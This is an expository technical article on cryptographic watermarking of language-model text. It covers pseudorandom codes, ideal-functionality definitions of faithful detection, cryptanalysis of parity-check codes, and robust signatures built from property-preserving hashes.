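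The result on judges is likely to become outdated first. The best judge was a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and Harel-Canada and colleagues say that better judges could make such attacks viable. They also relied on ten volunteers to review the attacked texts, and all three watermarks bias the choice of tokens, so none has the undetectability that faithfulness requires. A designer cannot safely base a specification on hoping that the assumptions fail. Whether or not they fail, the planting problem rules out equal quality as the predicate for a faithful scheme.

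### Limits on proofs rather than on watermarks

Some impossibility results restrict how a designer can prove that a scheme meets a specification, without ruling out the specification itself. *Black-Box Crypto is Useless for Pseudorandom Codes* (Garg, Gunn and Wang, 2025) proves such a result about the codes that undetectable watermarks depend on.

Alrabiah and colleagues explain that any undetectable, sound and robust watermark for a language model contains a pseudorandom code. If we ask the model for a random sequence of "apple" and "orange", we can read its answer as bits. Each answer looks random, and the detector still recognises it after some errors but rejects unrelated strings. Any barrier to constructing such codes is therefore also a barrier to constructing such watermarks.

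Cryptographers usually prefer to build on generic tools, such as one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. A black-box construction uses such a tool only through its inputs and outputs, and its proof works for any implementation of the tool. The theorem rules out black-box constructions of pseudorandom codes that tolerate a constant rate of random errors, even 1 per cent. It applies to constructions from public-key encryption, idealised hash functions and almost every other generic tool.

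If the error rate shrinks towards zero as the security parameter grows, a simple construction by Ghentiyala and Guruswami is enough. Its codeword consists of many short pieces, each containing a random string followed by the output of a keyed pseudorandom function on that string. The decoder looks for at least one undamaged piece. A 200-bit piece survives about 82 per cent of the time at an error rate of 0.1 per cent, but only about 7 times in 10 billion at an error rate of 10 per cent. Shorter pieces would survive more often, but their random strings would start to repeat, and an observer could notice the repetition.

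Garg and colleagues show that no cleverer construction avoids this limitation. They let the encoder and decoder share a secret random function, which is at least as useful as the generic tools. The function helps only if both sides evaluate it at the same point. If the decoder is likely to use a particular point, the designer can store the function's value there in the key. Otherwise, the errors in the codeword spread the decoder's choice over so many points that it almost never matches the encoder's. The designer can therefore remove the function. The resulting code's codewords would have to look random even to an observer with unlimited computing power, and no such code exists.

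The limit of one half holds regardless of which problems turn out to be hard, but a designer can avoid this barrier by relying on a specific hard problem. Alrabiah and colleagues, for example, base their ideal codes on learning parity with noise. Relying on a specific problem makes security less certain. According to Garg and colleagues, every known pseudorandom code either rests on an ad hoc assumption or has a known attack that distinguishes its codewords from random bits in quasipolynomial time, which is only slightly more than polynomial.

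## How close do existing schemes come to the ideal?

Cryptographers can already build a watermark that is faithful to the ideal for a model that outputs only fair coin flips, provided that learning parity with noise is hard enough. The corresponding scheme for a model that writes prose is undetectable and robust, but its detector accepts some texts that the ideal mechanism rejects. Both schemes use pseudorandom codes, whose codewords look random to anyone without the key.

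### A code made of hidden parity checks

Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (2024). An ordinary error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it even if some bits change. Redundancy creates a pattern, which Christ and Gunn hide in parity checks so that the string looks random. A parity check is a small set of positions, and a string passes it if it has an even number of 1s in those positions.

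The key generator picks many random checks on t positions each and keeps them secret. It then picks random strings that pass all the checks, and these strings form the encoding key. To make a codeword, the encoder adds a random selection of these strings modulo 2, flips a small share of the bits at random, and applies a fixed random mask. The decoder removes the mask and counts how many checks the string passes.

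An unrelated string passes each check with probability one half. If a fraction p of a codeword's bits has changed, including the encoder's own flips, it passes each check with probability

½ (1 + (1 − 2p)^t).

Suppose there are 1,000 checks, each on 3 positions. An unrelated string passes about 500 of them, with a standard deviation of about 16. A codeword with 20 per cent of its bits changed passes about 608, so the decoder can easily recognise it. With 10 positions per check, the same codeword would pass only about 503, too few to distinguish it from an unrelated string.

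But larger checks are harder for an attacker to find. A 1,000-bit codeword has about 166 million sets of three positions, which a computer can search, but more than 10^23 sets of ten. Christ and Gunn let t, the number of positions in each check, grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length n. The decoder can still recognise damaged codewords, while searching all possible checks takes slightly more than polynomial time.

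The encoder's random flips are also essential, because without them an observer could expose the pattern by solving linear equations. The flips turn this task into a version of learning parity with noise. The secret in each codeword has only about λ = (log n)² bits, so an attacker whose running time is polynomial in n can take 2^(O(√λ)) steps. The security proof therefore has to assume that the problem is hard even for attackers with that much time.

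Christ and Gunn proved that their code is robust only against errors chosen without seeing the keys or any codewords. Cohen and colleagues conjectured that the code is adaptively robust. Alrabiah and colleagues proved this for a slightly modified version, even against an attacker who holds the encoding key.

The strings in that key pass vastly more checks than the decoder uses, and the proof relies on the attacker being unable to tell which ones the decoder has chosen. We can therefore analyse the attack as if the decoder drew its checks after the attacker picked the errors. The main technical work is showing that any errors within the limit leave noticeably more than half of all the available checks intact. An attacker who knew the decoder's checks could defeat the decoder with far fewer errors.

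For detection alone, the proof works up to the limit of one half. To send a one-bit message, the encoder uses one key for 0 and another for 1, and the decoder returns a bit only if the string passes exactly one of the two keys' sets of checks. Codewords from the two keys differ in about half their positions, so a string that differs from one codeword in less than a quarter of its positions differs from the other in more than a quarter.

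### An ideal encoder and decoder

Alrabiah and colleagues then describe a trusted party that replaces both algorithms:

- **Encoding.** When a user submits a message, draw n fresh random bits, record them with the message, and return the bits.
- **Decoding.** When a user submits a string, look for a recorded string that differs from it in at most δn positions. Return the matching message, or report failure if there is no match. If several recorded strings match, choose one at random.

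A code has ideal security if no efficient attacker who can query an encoder and a decoder can tell whether they are the real pair or the ideal pair. This implies pseudorandomness, soundness and adaptive robustness. For example, an attacker who could make the real decoder fail by damaging a codeword within the allowed limit could tell the two pairs apart, because the ideal decoder never fails on such a codeword.

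The main theorem turns any adaptively δ-robust code for one-bit messages into an ideal code with the same δ, without further assumptions. The new code can carry messages whose length is a fixed fraction of the codeword's. Applied to the one-bit code above, the theorem gives ideal security for every δ below a quarter if learning parity with noise is hard for attackers running in 2^(O(√λ)) time.

### From adaptive robustness to ideal security

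The construction first extends the one-bit code to longer messages. The encoder draws a short random seed and encodes each of its bits with the one-bit code. It also encodes the message with an ordinary error-correcting code and masks the result with a long pseudorandom string expanded from the seed. Finally, it shuffles all the positions in a secret order so that an attacker can't concentrate all the changes on the encoding of a single seed bit.

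The resulting decoder may be too robust. Suppose the limit is 200 changes in 1,000 bits, but the decoder still recovers the message after 230. The ideal decoder would report failure, so a single query distinguishes the two. Answers beyond the limit could also leak information about the key. The real decoder must therefore determine exactly how far a string is from the original codeword, even though it has no log.

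The encoder attaches a random string r to the message m and uses a keyed pseudorandom function to derive its other random choices from r and m. A decoder that recovers r and m can then repeat the encoding, obtain the original codeword and count the positions where it differs from the received string. It reports failure if there are more than δn. The encoder also includes an authentication tag computed from r and m, which prevents an attacker from composing a string that decodes to a message nobody encoded.

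The proof replaces the real decoder's answers with ideal ones, one query at a time. If the submitted string is close to a logged codeword, adaptive robustness ensures that both decoders return the same message. If it is far from all of them, the tag and the exact count ensure that both report failure. Once every answer comes from the log, decoding no longer uses the key, so pseudorandomness lets us replace the codewords with random bits.

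The exact count works only if the decoder can recover r and m. The method therefore works only up to an error rate of a quarter, the limit for codes that carry a message, even when the user only wants detection.

A public encoding key makes the ideal harder to define, because attackers can make codewords that never enter the log. In the comparison world for this case, the trusted party answers from the log when it finds a match and otherwise runs the real decoder. Alrabiah and colleagues name the property CCA security, after the standard notion of security for encryption against attackers who can request decryptions, and do not call this world ideal. Their construction tolerates a much smaller share of errors, at most 1 in 32. Its proof also needs the random oracle model, which treats a hash function as a random function that everyone can query.

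### A faithful watermark for coin flips

Song and Shahabi show that an ideal code is a faithful watermark for a model that outputs uniform random bits. Wat ignores the prompt and returns fresh codewords that all carry the same fixed message. Ver accepts a block if the decoder recovers that message. The target is the block rule from earlier, tolerating δn changed bits and allowing detector queries only between blocks.

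The proof compares three arrangements:

| Arrangement | Source of the text | Source of the verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Wat | Ver |
| Ideal | Random bits | Log |
| Mixed | Wat | Log |

Ideal security means that no efficient user can tell the real arrangement from the ideal one. The ideal and mixed arrangements are also indistinguishable, because users can keep their own copy of the log and so learn nothing from verdicts based on it. Therefore, no efficient user can tell the real arrangement from the mixed one, which differs from it only in the source of the verdicts.

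If a user could find a text on which Ver and the log disagree, they could tell those two arrangements apart by submitting it and comparing the answer with their own log. Users can therefore find such a text with only negligible probability, as faithfulness requires. With 1,000-bit blocks and δ equal to 0.2, both the detector and the ideal mechanism accept a block with 200 changed bits and reject one with 201, unless it is close to another block.

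### Embedding the code in real text

A language model has its own probabilities, and the text must follow them. Song and Shahabi use an embedding rule from Christ and Gunn, which nudges each bit of the response towards the next bit of the codeword as far as the model's probabilities allow. If the model gives probability p to a 1 and the codeword's bit is c, the program outputs 1 with probability

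p − (−1)^c · min(p, 1 − p).

The codeword's bit looks like a fair coin flip, so the probability of a 1 averages to exactly p. However, each bit of the response differs from the codeword's bit with probability |p − ½|.

| Model's probability of a 1 | Output is 1 if the codeword has 1 | Output is 1 if the codeword has 0 | Mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 70% | 100% | 40% | 20% |
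| 90% | 100% | 80% | 40% |
| 99% | 100% | 98% | 49% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Where the next token is certain, the response matches the codeword only by chance. Those positions therefore contain no trace of the mark, and the mismatches reduce the number of edits the watermark can tolerate.

The ideal mechanism must therefore leave out text that is too predictable to mark. Song and Shahabi sum |p − ½| over the bits of a block and call the result its predictive potential. This sum is the expected number of mismatches, and a high value means that the block was predictable. Their selection rule credits a block of n bits only if it starts at a block boundary and its sum is at most βn, for a constant β. A page that the model copies on request contributes about one half per bit, so the rule rejects it, as attribution soundness requires.

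They prove that the scheme is undetectable and robust for this rule if the code can tolerate the promised number of edits plus γn mismatches, where γ is slightly larger than β and below a quarter. The margin between β and γ allows for more mismatches than expected. For example, if a block of 1,000 bits has an expected 50 mismatches, all independent, and the code allows for 100, the chance of reaching 100 is at most about 4 in a billion.

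This rule is very hard for ordinary prose to meet. Since β is below a quarter, the model must on average give the likelier value of each bit a probability below 75 per cent. Alrabiah and colleagues estimate that typical models produce about one bit of entropy per word, but a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens needs 18 bits per token. If one of those bits is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and the other 17 are certain, those 17 match the codeword half the time. The overall mismatch rate is then 47 per cent, and the text would get no credit under the rule. The token-level embedding of Mazor and colleagues avoids spreading one uncertain choice over many predictable bits, so it can work with much less entropy.

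### A text that the detector accepts and the ideal rejects

The scheme isn't faithful even for text that passes the selection rule. For example, suppose each block has 1,000 bits and an ideal code recognises a codeword after up to 200 changes. The designer reserves 100 of these changes for mismatches and promises to tolerate 100 edits.

A user asks the model for random bits. The model gives each value a probability of one half, so there are no mismatches and the response is exactly a codeword. The user then changes 150 bits, which leaves the text 150 changes from both the codeword and the response. That is close enough to the codeword for the detector to accept it, but the ideal mechanism rejects it because it tolerates only 100 changes to the response. The user doesn't need a key, and the two verdicts disagree practically every time.

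Raising the promised tolerance to 200 would fix this case but break others. The table also includes a less random response that still passes the selection rule, edited at random positions.

| Response | Mismatches | Edits | Distance from the codeword | Detector | Ideal with tolerance 100 | Ideal with tolerance 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random bits | 0 | 150 | 150 | Accept | Reject | Accept |
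| Less random text | 90 | 100 | At most 190 | Accept | Accept | Accept |
| Less random text | 90 | 150 | About 213 | Usually reject | Reject | Accept |

The distance in the last row is less than 240 because some edits happen to undo mismatches. The ideal mechanism gives a different result from the detector for the first row if the tolerance is 100, and usually for the last row if it is 200.

A designer could let the tolerance vary with each block's predictability, but this would only narrow the gap. The ledger and the model's probabilities give only the expected number of mismatches, and the detector's result depends on the actual number. A decision based on the expected number would therefore still disagree with the detector near the limit.

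The error in this example does not put an innocent author at risk, since 850 of the 1,000 bits come directly from the model. It would mislead someone who assumed that the detector rejects any text changed beyond the promised tolerance, such as a writer who had changed more than a tenth of a generated passage.

### Two ideal mechanisms instead of one

Song and Shahabi's repair is to compare the detector with a pair of ideal mechanisms. The lower one, R, accepts only texts that the detector must accept. The upper one, S, accepts every text that the detector is allowed to accept. At the time s of each query, the detector must satisfy

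R_s(ζ) ≤ Ver(ζ) ≤ S_s(ζ)

except with negligible probability. A violation on the left is a false negative, and one on the right is a false positive. When R and S are the same, this is ordinary faithfulness.

In the example, the lower mechanism accepts texts within 100 edits of a sufficiently unpredictable block. Song and Shahabi leave the choice of lower and upper mechanisms to the designer, but we can work out a suitable upper one. The detector accepts a text only if it is within 200 changes of a codeword. If the unedited response is also within 200 changes of that codeword, the text and the response differ in at most 400 places. An upper tolerance slightly above 400 should be enough, since the margin covers responses that the detector only just misses. This tolerance still excludes unrelated text, because a random string differs from a given block in about 500 places, with a standard deviation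 of about 16.

After an acceptance, a teacher would know the text is within roughly 400 changes of something the model wrote. After a rejection, the teacher would know the text is not within 100 changes of any block the selection rule credits. Texts in between can get either verdict without violating the specification. Canetti's signature functionality also leaves some verdicts open, by letting the attacker choose them. But the wider the gap between R and S, the less a verdict means, so Song and Shahabi want the two as close as possible.

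### What the proofs leave open at realistic sizes

These theorems describe what happens as the security parameter grows, but a provider has to choose specific parameters, and the length of a single response limits the length of the codeword. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much computation attacks on Christ and Gunn's code would take at such sizes in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*. "LDPC" stands for low-density parity-check, meaning each check covers only a few positions.

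Wang and colleagues considered codewords of up to 131,072 bits, enough for a 4,096-token response at a generous 32 bits per token. Christ and Gunn had not specified concrete parameters, so Wang's team took the missing ones from a related watermark for images. In the table, k bits means about 2^k operations, and designers commonly aim for 128 bits. The third column gives the security level that the parameters are supposed to provide.

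| Positions per check | Changed bits tolerated | Intended security | Cost of detecting the mark | Cost of removing the mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 48 bits | 21–23 bits | 72 bits |
| 7 | 14% | 107 bits | 43–52 bits | 74 bits |
| 10 | 10% | 148 bits | 66–73 bits | 74 bits |
| 14 | 7% | 202 bits | 94–100 bits | 73 bits |

With three positions per check, an attacker can detect the mark in about 2^22 (four million) operations, which is trivial for any computer. More positions make the mark harder for an attacker to detect but less tolerant of edits. With more than 14, the decoder can't correct the errors that Wang and colleagues observed in unedited images.

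These attacks do not contradict the theorems. The proof of pseudorandomness requires the number of positions per check to grow with the codeword's length, so it does not cover a fixed size of three. But designers do use that size, including in most settings of the image watermark. All the attacks also assume that the attacker holds the encoding key, whereas in the definitions of ideal security and faithfulness the attacker can only submit queries. A provider that marks its own text does not need to publish the encoding key.

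The removal attack places changes where they do the most damage, so the decoder fails after a number of changes it would survive if they were random. Wang and colleagues argue that the attack also breaks stronger definitions, including adaptive robustness. But the proof by Alrabiah and colleagues allows for the worst case, in which none of the attacker's changes undoes any of the encoder's flips. The attack should therefore succeed only against codes whose designers assumed random errors. A designer who follows the proof has to claim a lower error tolerance for the same code.

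The most discouraging result for text watermarks comes from an experiment with no attacker. Wang and colleagues embedded the code bit by bit in 1,024-token responses from a DeepSeek model with seven billion parameters. They varied the temperature, a setting that makes the model's choices more random when raised. At temperatures of 1.0 and 1.2, the intended detector couldn't find the mark. At 1.4 it found the mark in 60 per cent of responses, but the text was hard to read and often switched languages. At 1.6 and 1.8 detection improved further, but the text became almost unreadable. These results agree with the calculation above, in which ordinary prose produces mismatches in nearly half the bits. The experiment did not test token-level embedding, so it is evidence against this way of embedding the code rather than against pseudorandom codes in general.

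Wang and colleagues, whose paper the USENIX Security 2026 conference accepted, also propose three defences:

- **Larger parameters.** Longer codewords and larger checks make the attacks more expensive. To reach 128 bits against removal, a codeword would need more than 2^24 bits, or over half a million tokens at 32 bits each. The longest responses they considered had 32,768 tokens.
- **Safer key generation.** One of the detection attacks exploits keys in which parts of the encoding key repeat. With three or four positions per check, the shortcut used to generate keys for text produces such keys almost every time. The remedy is to draw the secret checks first and derive the encoding key from them, which takes longer but makes these keys very rare. Alrabiah and colleagues already define key generation in this order.
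- **More noise in image watermarks.** The image scheme adds too few random flips, and its decoding method forces the checks to stay small. Wang and colleagues recommend more flips and a different decoder.

### Newer codes

Even with larger parameters, an attacker can still search for the small hidden checks. Christ, Golowich and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles*, point out that all earlier pseudorandom codes hide some small structure of this kind. Their code starts from a standard error-correcting code and disguises it in three ways. The encoder puts the positions in a secret order, relabels the symbols at each position according to a secret table, and replaces some symbols at random. The detector reverses the first two steps and uses the standard code's decoder to correct the errors.

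This code has three advantages over its predecessors. No known attack breaks it in only slightly more than polynomial time. It tolerates a constant rate of insertions and deletions as well as substitutions, while using a binary alphabet. It is robust even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who holds the detection key, a case that Song and Shahabi listed as open in the same month.

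Its pseudorandomness depends on the permuted codes conjecture, a new assumption that the disguised codewords look random. The conjecture follows from an older one that cryptographers had used for private database searches. Christ, Golowich and colleagues also prove that a set of codewords about as many as the logarithm of their length is statistically almost indistinguishable from random strings, but an attacker may see far more codewords than that. They also show that the disguise fails for some codes if the encoder omits any of the three steps, so there is little room to simplify it.

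The resulting watermark works at any constant rate of entropy per token, but the share of edits it provably survives scales with roughly the seventh power of that rate, so halving the rate cuts the share by a factor of about 128. The method also doesn't allow a public encoding key.

Several papers from 2026 study public-key codes. Döttling, Joux and colleagues (2026), in *Chosen Ciphertext Secure Pseudorandom Codes in the Standard Model*, achieve CCA security without a random oracle, under a broad range of standard assumptions, and tolerate a constant fraction of attacker-chosen errors. Their second public-key code has strong adaptive robustness. Its security rests on a new family of assumptions called Noisy McEliece, and they conjecture that attacks on it take far more than quasipolynomial time. Chen, Mao and Yi (2026), in *Advancing Pseudorandom Codes*, replace the hidden parity checks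 with a structure that the decoder finds by searching small windows of the codeword. They also avoid the random oracle, but their security definition lets the attacker query the decoder only before receiving the codeword under attack. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) addresses public-key codes for insertions and deletions.

Better codes can make the mark harder to detect without a key and harder to remove, but they don't restore faithfulness for real language models. In the 1,000-bit example, the code already behaved exactly like its ideal version, but the detector and the ideal mechanism still disagreed because the number of mismatches varied with the predictability of the text. This would happen with any code the provider embedded in the same way.

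## Can a watermark be both robust and unforgeable?

Pseudorandom codes tolerate edits, but on real text the detector accepts some strings that it should reject. Nobody can feasibly forge a digital signature, even with the public key, but changing a single bit of the signed message makes the signature invalid. A provider that wants everyone to be able to check which texts are its own, even after light editing, needs a watermark that both tolerates edits and resists forgery.

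Under some definitions, a watermark cannot be both robust and unforgeable. Aremu, Hussein and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection*, call a watermark unforgeable if no efficient attacker can produce an accepted text other than the exact responses it received. Any edited copy that the detector still recognises is then a forgery. The definition by Lin and colleagues avoids this contradiction because it forbids only accepted texts that are far from every response.

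*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* had already relaxed the definition in another way. Any text the detector accepts must share a run of consecutive tokens, of some minimum length, with a genuine response. The detector must also accept any text that keeps a long enough run from a genuine response unchanged. These requirements are compatible as long as the run that guarantees detection is at least as long as the run that every accepted text must contain. A student can therefore add an introduction to a copied passage without removing the mark. But if the student changes a word every few lines, no long run survives and detection is no longer guaranteed.

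### Signing one block and hiding the signature in the next

The paper gives two reasons for letting anyone run the detector. A person who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical records may not want to send the summary to the provider. A court deciding whether a provider's model wrote something harmful can hardly rely on the provider's own test. Publishing the key of an ordinary secret-key scheme would not help, because anyone could then mark any text.

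A digital signature separates the ability to sign from the ability to check. Christ and Gunn used signatures in this way in their 2024 paper on pseudorandom codes. Their scheme and the publicly detectable one share a basic plan:

1. The model writes a block of text.
2. The provider signs the block with its secret key.
3. As the model writes the next block, the program hides the signature in it.

The detector extracts the signature from the second block and uses the public key to check it against the first. If an attacker gets the detector to accept a new first block, they have forged a signature.

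Christ and Gunn hide the signature with a pseudorandom code, while the publicly detectable scheme uses rejection sampling. To hide one bit, the program draws a short group of tokens from the model and redraws the group until its one-bit hash matches the bit, which takes about two attempts on average. The program also masks the signature with a hash of the first block so that the hidden bits look random, and adds an error-correcting code in case some groups are too predictable to produce the right bit.

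Both schemes tolerate some changes to the second block but none to the first. Suppose a response has 20 blocks of 10,000 bits each. An editor who changes one bit in each of the first 19 blocks invalidates every signature but leaves more than 99.99 per cent of the text untouched. Careless editing would also work, because if someone changes one bit in a thousand at random, a given block stays intact only about 5 times in 100,000.

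Shorter blocks would survive more often, but a block must be long enough to hide a signature. Cohen and colleagues calculate that the publicly detectable scheme needs an unaltered run of 2ℓ(1 + s) tokens, where ℓ is the number of tokens in a group and s is the length of the signature in bits. The factor of 2 ensures that the run contains a complete block and its signature wherever the run begins. With groups of ten tokens and a compact signature of 384 bits, the run must be 7,700 tokens long.

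### A guarantee that came before a scheme

In December 2025 Song and Shahabi described these schemes in terms of ideal attribution. They defined an ideal mechanism that accepts a two-block text only if its first block exactly matches a block in the ledger. They proved that, except with negligible probability, a version of Christ and Gunn's scheme accepts only texts that the ideal mechanism also accepts, even if the attacker holds the public key.

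The specified mechanism rejects a text if one bit of its first block has changed, so any scheme that meets the specification must also reject it. Hiding signatures better would not fix this, because robustness required a signature scheme that accepts messages close to the signed one and rejects messages far from it.

Song and Shahabi called for a "robust digital signature" with these properties and left its construction to future work. They conjectured that it could use secure sketches, which Dodis, Ostrovsky, Reyzin and Smith had studied for data such as fingerprints. Two sensor readings of the same finger are never identical, but a secure sketch is a short string that lets one recover the original reading from a new one close to it.

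Ten weeks later, in February 2026, Lin, Shahabi and Song published a construction. This is the clearest case so far of a watermark specification coming before any scheme that meets it. It is a weaker test of the method than the dates suggest, because two of the three authors had also written the specification, and the December paper thanks the third, Huijia Lin, for helpful discussions. They may already have had the construction in mind. The February paper also uses games rather than an ideal functionality, but its definition compares the detector's verdict with a log of everything the attacker received from the model. This log plays the same role as the ledger.

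### A hash that can measure distance

An ordinary cryptographic hash condenses a text into a short string that changes completely if one bit of the text changes. Signing such a hash therefore can't tolerate edits. A property-preserving hash, which Boyle, LaVigne and Vaikuntanathan introduced in 2019, keeps enough information to answer one yes-or-no question about two texts. Here the question is whether they are close under a predicate Φ. An algorithm called Eval answers it from the hashes alone:

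Eval(h(x), h(x′)) = Φ(x, x′).

This must hold except with negligible probability even if an attacker knows the hash function h and chooses both texts to make Eval fail.

A short hash can locate an edit. Suppose, for example, that a text has 7 bits. We write the position of each 1 as a binary number and add these numbers without carrying. The text 1011001 has 1s in positions 1, 3, 4 and 7, or 001, 011, 100 and 111 in binary, and their sum is 001. If someone flips the fifth bit, the sum becomes 100. The two sums differ by 101, which is binary for 5, so a three-bit hash is enough to find the change.

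This works only if at most one bit has changed. Flipping the first and fourth bits also shifts the sum by 101, so it would look like a change to the fifth. The full hash therefore also contains an ordinary collision-resistant hash of the text, for which nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same hash. The detector reverses the suspected change, hashes the result and compares it with this second hash. If they don't match, the texts differ in more than one position.

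Practical constructions replace the sum with a stronger error-correcting code, which produces a short list of possible changes for the detector to try. Lin and colleagues adapt one such construction from work on secure sketches, as the conjecture had suggested. It is closely related to a property-preserving hash but isn't strictly one, because the detector needs the candidate text itself and not just its hash, though a watermark detector always has that text.

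### A signature that survives edits

To sign a block y, the provider computes the hash h(y) and signs it with an ordinary signature scheme to get a string τ. The robust signature is the pair (h(y), τ). To verify a candidate ζ, the detector checks that τ is a valid signature on h(y), then uses h(y) to check that ζ is close to y. Both checks succeed if ζ is a lightly edited copy of y.

The proof of unforgeability considers an attacker who gets a block ζ accepted with some signature, although ζ is far from every block the provider signed with it. There are two possibilities:

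- **The attacker never received this signature.** It must then have produced a new pair (h(y), τ) that the ordinary scheme accepts, which breaks that scheme.
- **The provider issued this signature for some block y.** Then ζ is far from y, but the hash reports that they are close. The attacker has found two texts on which the hash fails, which its security guarantee rules out.

The ordinary scheme has to be strongly unforgeable, so that even a new signature on an old message counts as a forgery.

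The watermark then hides each block's robust signature in the next block, as in the earlier plan. The first block has no predecessor, so it hides a random string. The hiding method must leave the text looking unchanged and let the detector recover the signature from a lightly edited block, but it doesn't have to reject anything.

This detector measures the distance to the model's response itself, which avoids the problem that made watermarks based only on codes unfaithful on real text. Their detectors measured the distance to a hidden codeword, and an edited text could be closer to that codeword than the model's response was. If a passage is too predictable to hold a signature, the provider loses the mark on that passage, but this doesn't help an attacker get unrelated text accepted.

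Suppose each block has 10,000 bits and the scheme tolerates 300 changes per block. The table compares ordinary and robust signatures, assuming the hiding method also tolerates exactly 300 changes.

| Changes to the first block | Changes to the second block | Ordinary signature | Robust signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept | Accept |
| None | 200 | Accept | Accept |
| 1 | None | Reject | Accept |
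| 200 | 200 | Reject | Accept |
| 400 | None | Reject | Reject |

### What an accepted text has to contain

Like the ideal mechanism, the detector slides a window along the text and accepts if any position passes. The window here is two blocks long, so an attacker can copy two genuine blocks and surround them with pages of hateful material. The detector accepts the whole text, but this is not a forgery under the definition, because the text contains a passage close to a real response.

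Lin and colleagues reduce this problem by checking longer chains. The designer picks a number r, and the detector accepts only if it finds r consecutive blocks in which every block except the last has a valid signature in the next block. The proof works backwards along the chain. If a block in the text is close to the model's fifth block, the detector recovers the signature of the model's fourth block from it. The preceding block in the text must then be close to the model's fourth block, or the signature would not verify. An attacker therefore can't build a chain from pieces of several responses. But longer chains make the mark easier to lose, since an honest copy must contain r blocks in a row with only light edits.

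The detector guarantees only that the first r − 1 blocks of the chain are close to a real response, because no later block signs the last one. In the public-key version, the key for hiding messages is public, so an attacker can extract a genuine signature and hide it in a new block written with another model. The detector then accepts the genuine blocks followed by the attacker's block. The attacker's block can make up half of the accepted passage with two-block windows, or a tenth with ten-block chains.

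Lin and colleagues therefore state the robustness and unforgeability guarantees for different lengths. In terms of Song and Shahabi's paired ideal mechanisms, the lower mechanism requires r blocks to be close to a response, and the upper one requires only r − 1. They hope that better ways of hiding messages will narrow the gap.

### Recovering the original passage

The detector can use the hash to find which bits have changed, reverse the edits, and return the model's original words, without needing the model or the prompt. In the 7-bit example, it would flip the fifth bit back.

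Lin and colleagues prove that every property-preserving hash for the Hamming predicate lets the detector recover the original from a close candidate, provided the tolerance is below half the bits. Suppose the hash accepts up to 300 differences and the candidate has 120. The detector flips the candidate's bits one after another until the hash rejects, then undoes the last flip, which leaves exactly 300 differences. It then tries flipping each bit on its own. Flipping a wrong bit reduces the distance to 299, so the hash still accepts, while flipping a correct bit raises it to 301, so the hash rejects. After testing every bit, the detector can correct the wrong ones and recover the whole original.

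This lets the detector give a teacher the source passage to compare with an essay. For the hateful text, recovery would show that the provider's model wrote only an innocent passage. Under Lin and colleagues' guarantee, the detector must recover the original of every long enough copied passage, except for its last block, and must recover only text that the model wrote.

The ideal mechanism returns only 0 or 1, so it does not cover recovery. To include recovery, the trusted party would have to return the matching entry from its log. The person asking must already hold a close copy of the passage, which limits how much of the log this reveals.

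### How much editing do the two versions tolerate?

The secret-key version hides signatures with an ideal pseudorandom code, which exists if learning parity with noise is hard enough. It also requires collision-resistant hashing and strongly unforgeable signatures. It tolerates changes to a constant fraction of the bits in each block. If the code corrects errors in 20 per cent of the bits and embedding it in the text uses up 12 of those 20 percentage points, edits can change at most 8 per cent of the bits.

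The length of the signature sets another limit. The hash has to distinguish all the possible sets of changes, so its length grows with the tolerance. It must be at least about 8 per cent as long as the block for a tolerance of 1 per cent, 29 per cent for 5 per cent, and 47 per cent for 10 per cent. The next block has to carry this hash and survive the same amount of editing. Even with coin-flip text and the best possible codes, information theory limits the tolerance to about 11 per cent, and known codes tolerate less.

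The entropy condition that Lin and colleagues state for this version appears to contain a mistake. If the embedding may cause errors in a fraction ε of the bits, where ε is below a quarter, they require a block of n bits to have at least 4√(½ − ε) · n bits of min-entropy, a measure based on the probability of the most likely outcome. That is more than 2n, but a block of n bits can have at most n. Their proof needs only that the embedding causes errors in no more than a fraction ε of the bits. The result therefore holds for coin flips, where embedding causes no errors. Embedding bit by bit in ordinary prose causes errors in nearly half the positions, far more than the proof allows.

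The public-key version instead hides signatures by rejection sampling. It needs the same hashes and signatures, and its proof relies on the random oracle model. Every group of ℓ bits in the text must be unpredictable enough for the program to steer the group's hash. This version tolerates a much smaller fraction of changes, and that fraction shrinks as the block grows. A block of n bits can hide about n/ℓ bits, and a hash that tolerates a fraction δ of changes needs about δ · n · log n bits, so δ can be at most about 1/(ℓ log n).

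If a group is ten tokens long, or 170 bits at 17 bits per token, and a block has a million bits, the tolerance is about one changed bit in 3,400, ignoring constant factors. The first group in each block must also survive unchanged, because the mask on the hidden bits depends on it. Such a block would be about 59,000 tokens long. Even without any tolerance for edits, hiding a 256-bit hash and a 384-bit signature would take 6,400 tokens. Few chatbot responses are that long, so the public-key version is far from practical for a chatbot.

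Using the pseudorandom code with a public key would not solve the problem. Song and Shahabi note that existing codes provably lose their robustness against an attacker who holds the decoding key, even for coin-flip text. In codes based on hidden parity checks, that key reveals the checks. Signatures still prevent forgery, but they can't stop the attacker from removing the mark. The permuted code of Christ, Golowich and colleagues resists removal even by someone with the detection key. It might give a public-key version with a higher tolerance, if it can be made to carry a long enough signature.

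Both versions count substitutions within aligned blocks, so inserting a word in the middle of a block leaves about a quarter of its bits mismatched, assuming the bits are random. Doing this in every second block removes the mark. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their predicate misses many ways of removing a watermark. They believe signatures robust to insertions and deletions are achievable, with a predicate that accepts a small number of edits, rejects a very large number, and leaves the cases in between unspecified.

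### The argument that images are harder

A year before this construction, *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez et al., 2025) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about images. The standard way to prove an image's origin is to attach a signed record to the file, as C2PA does. Anyone can check the record and nobody can forge it, but it is easy to remove from the image. Existing image watermarks survive ordinary processing, but their owners can't publish the detector without weakening security.

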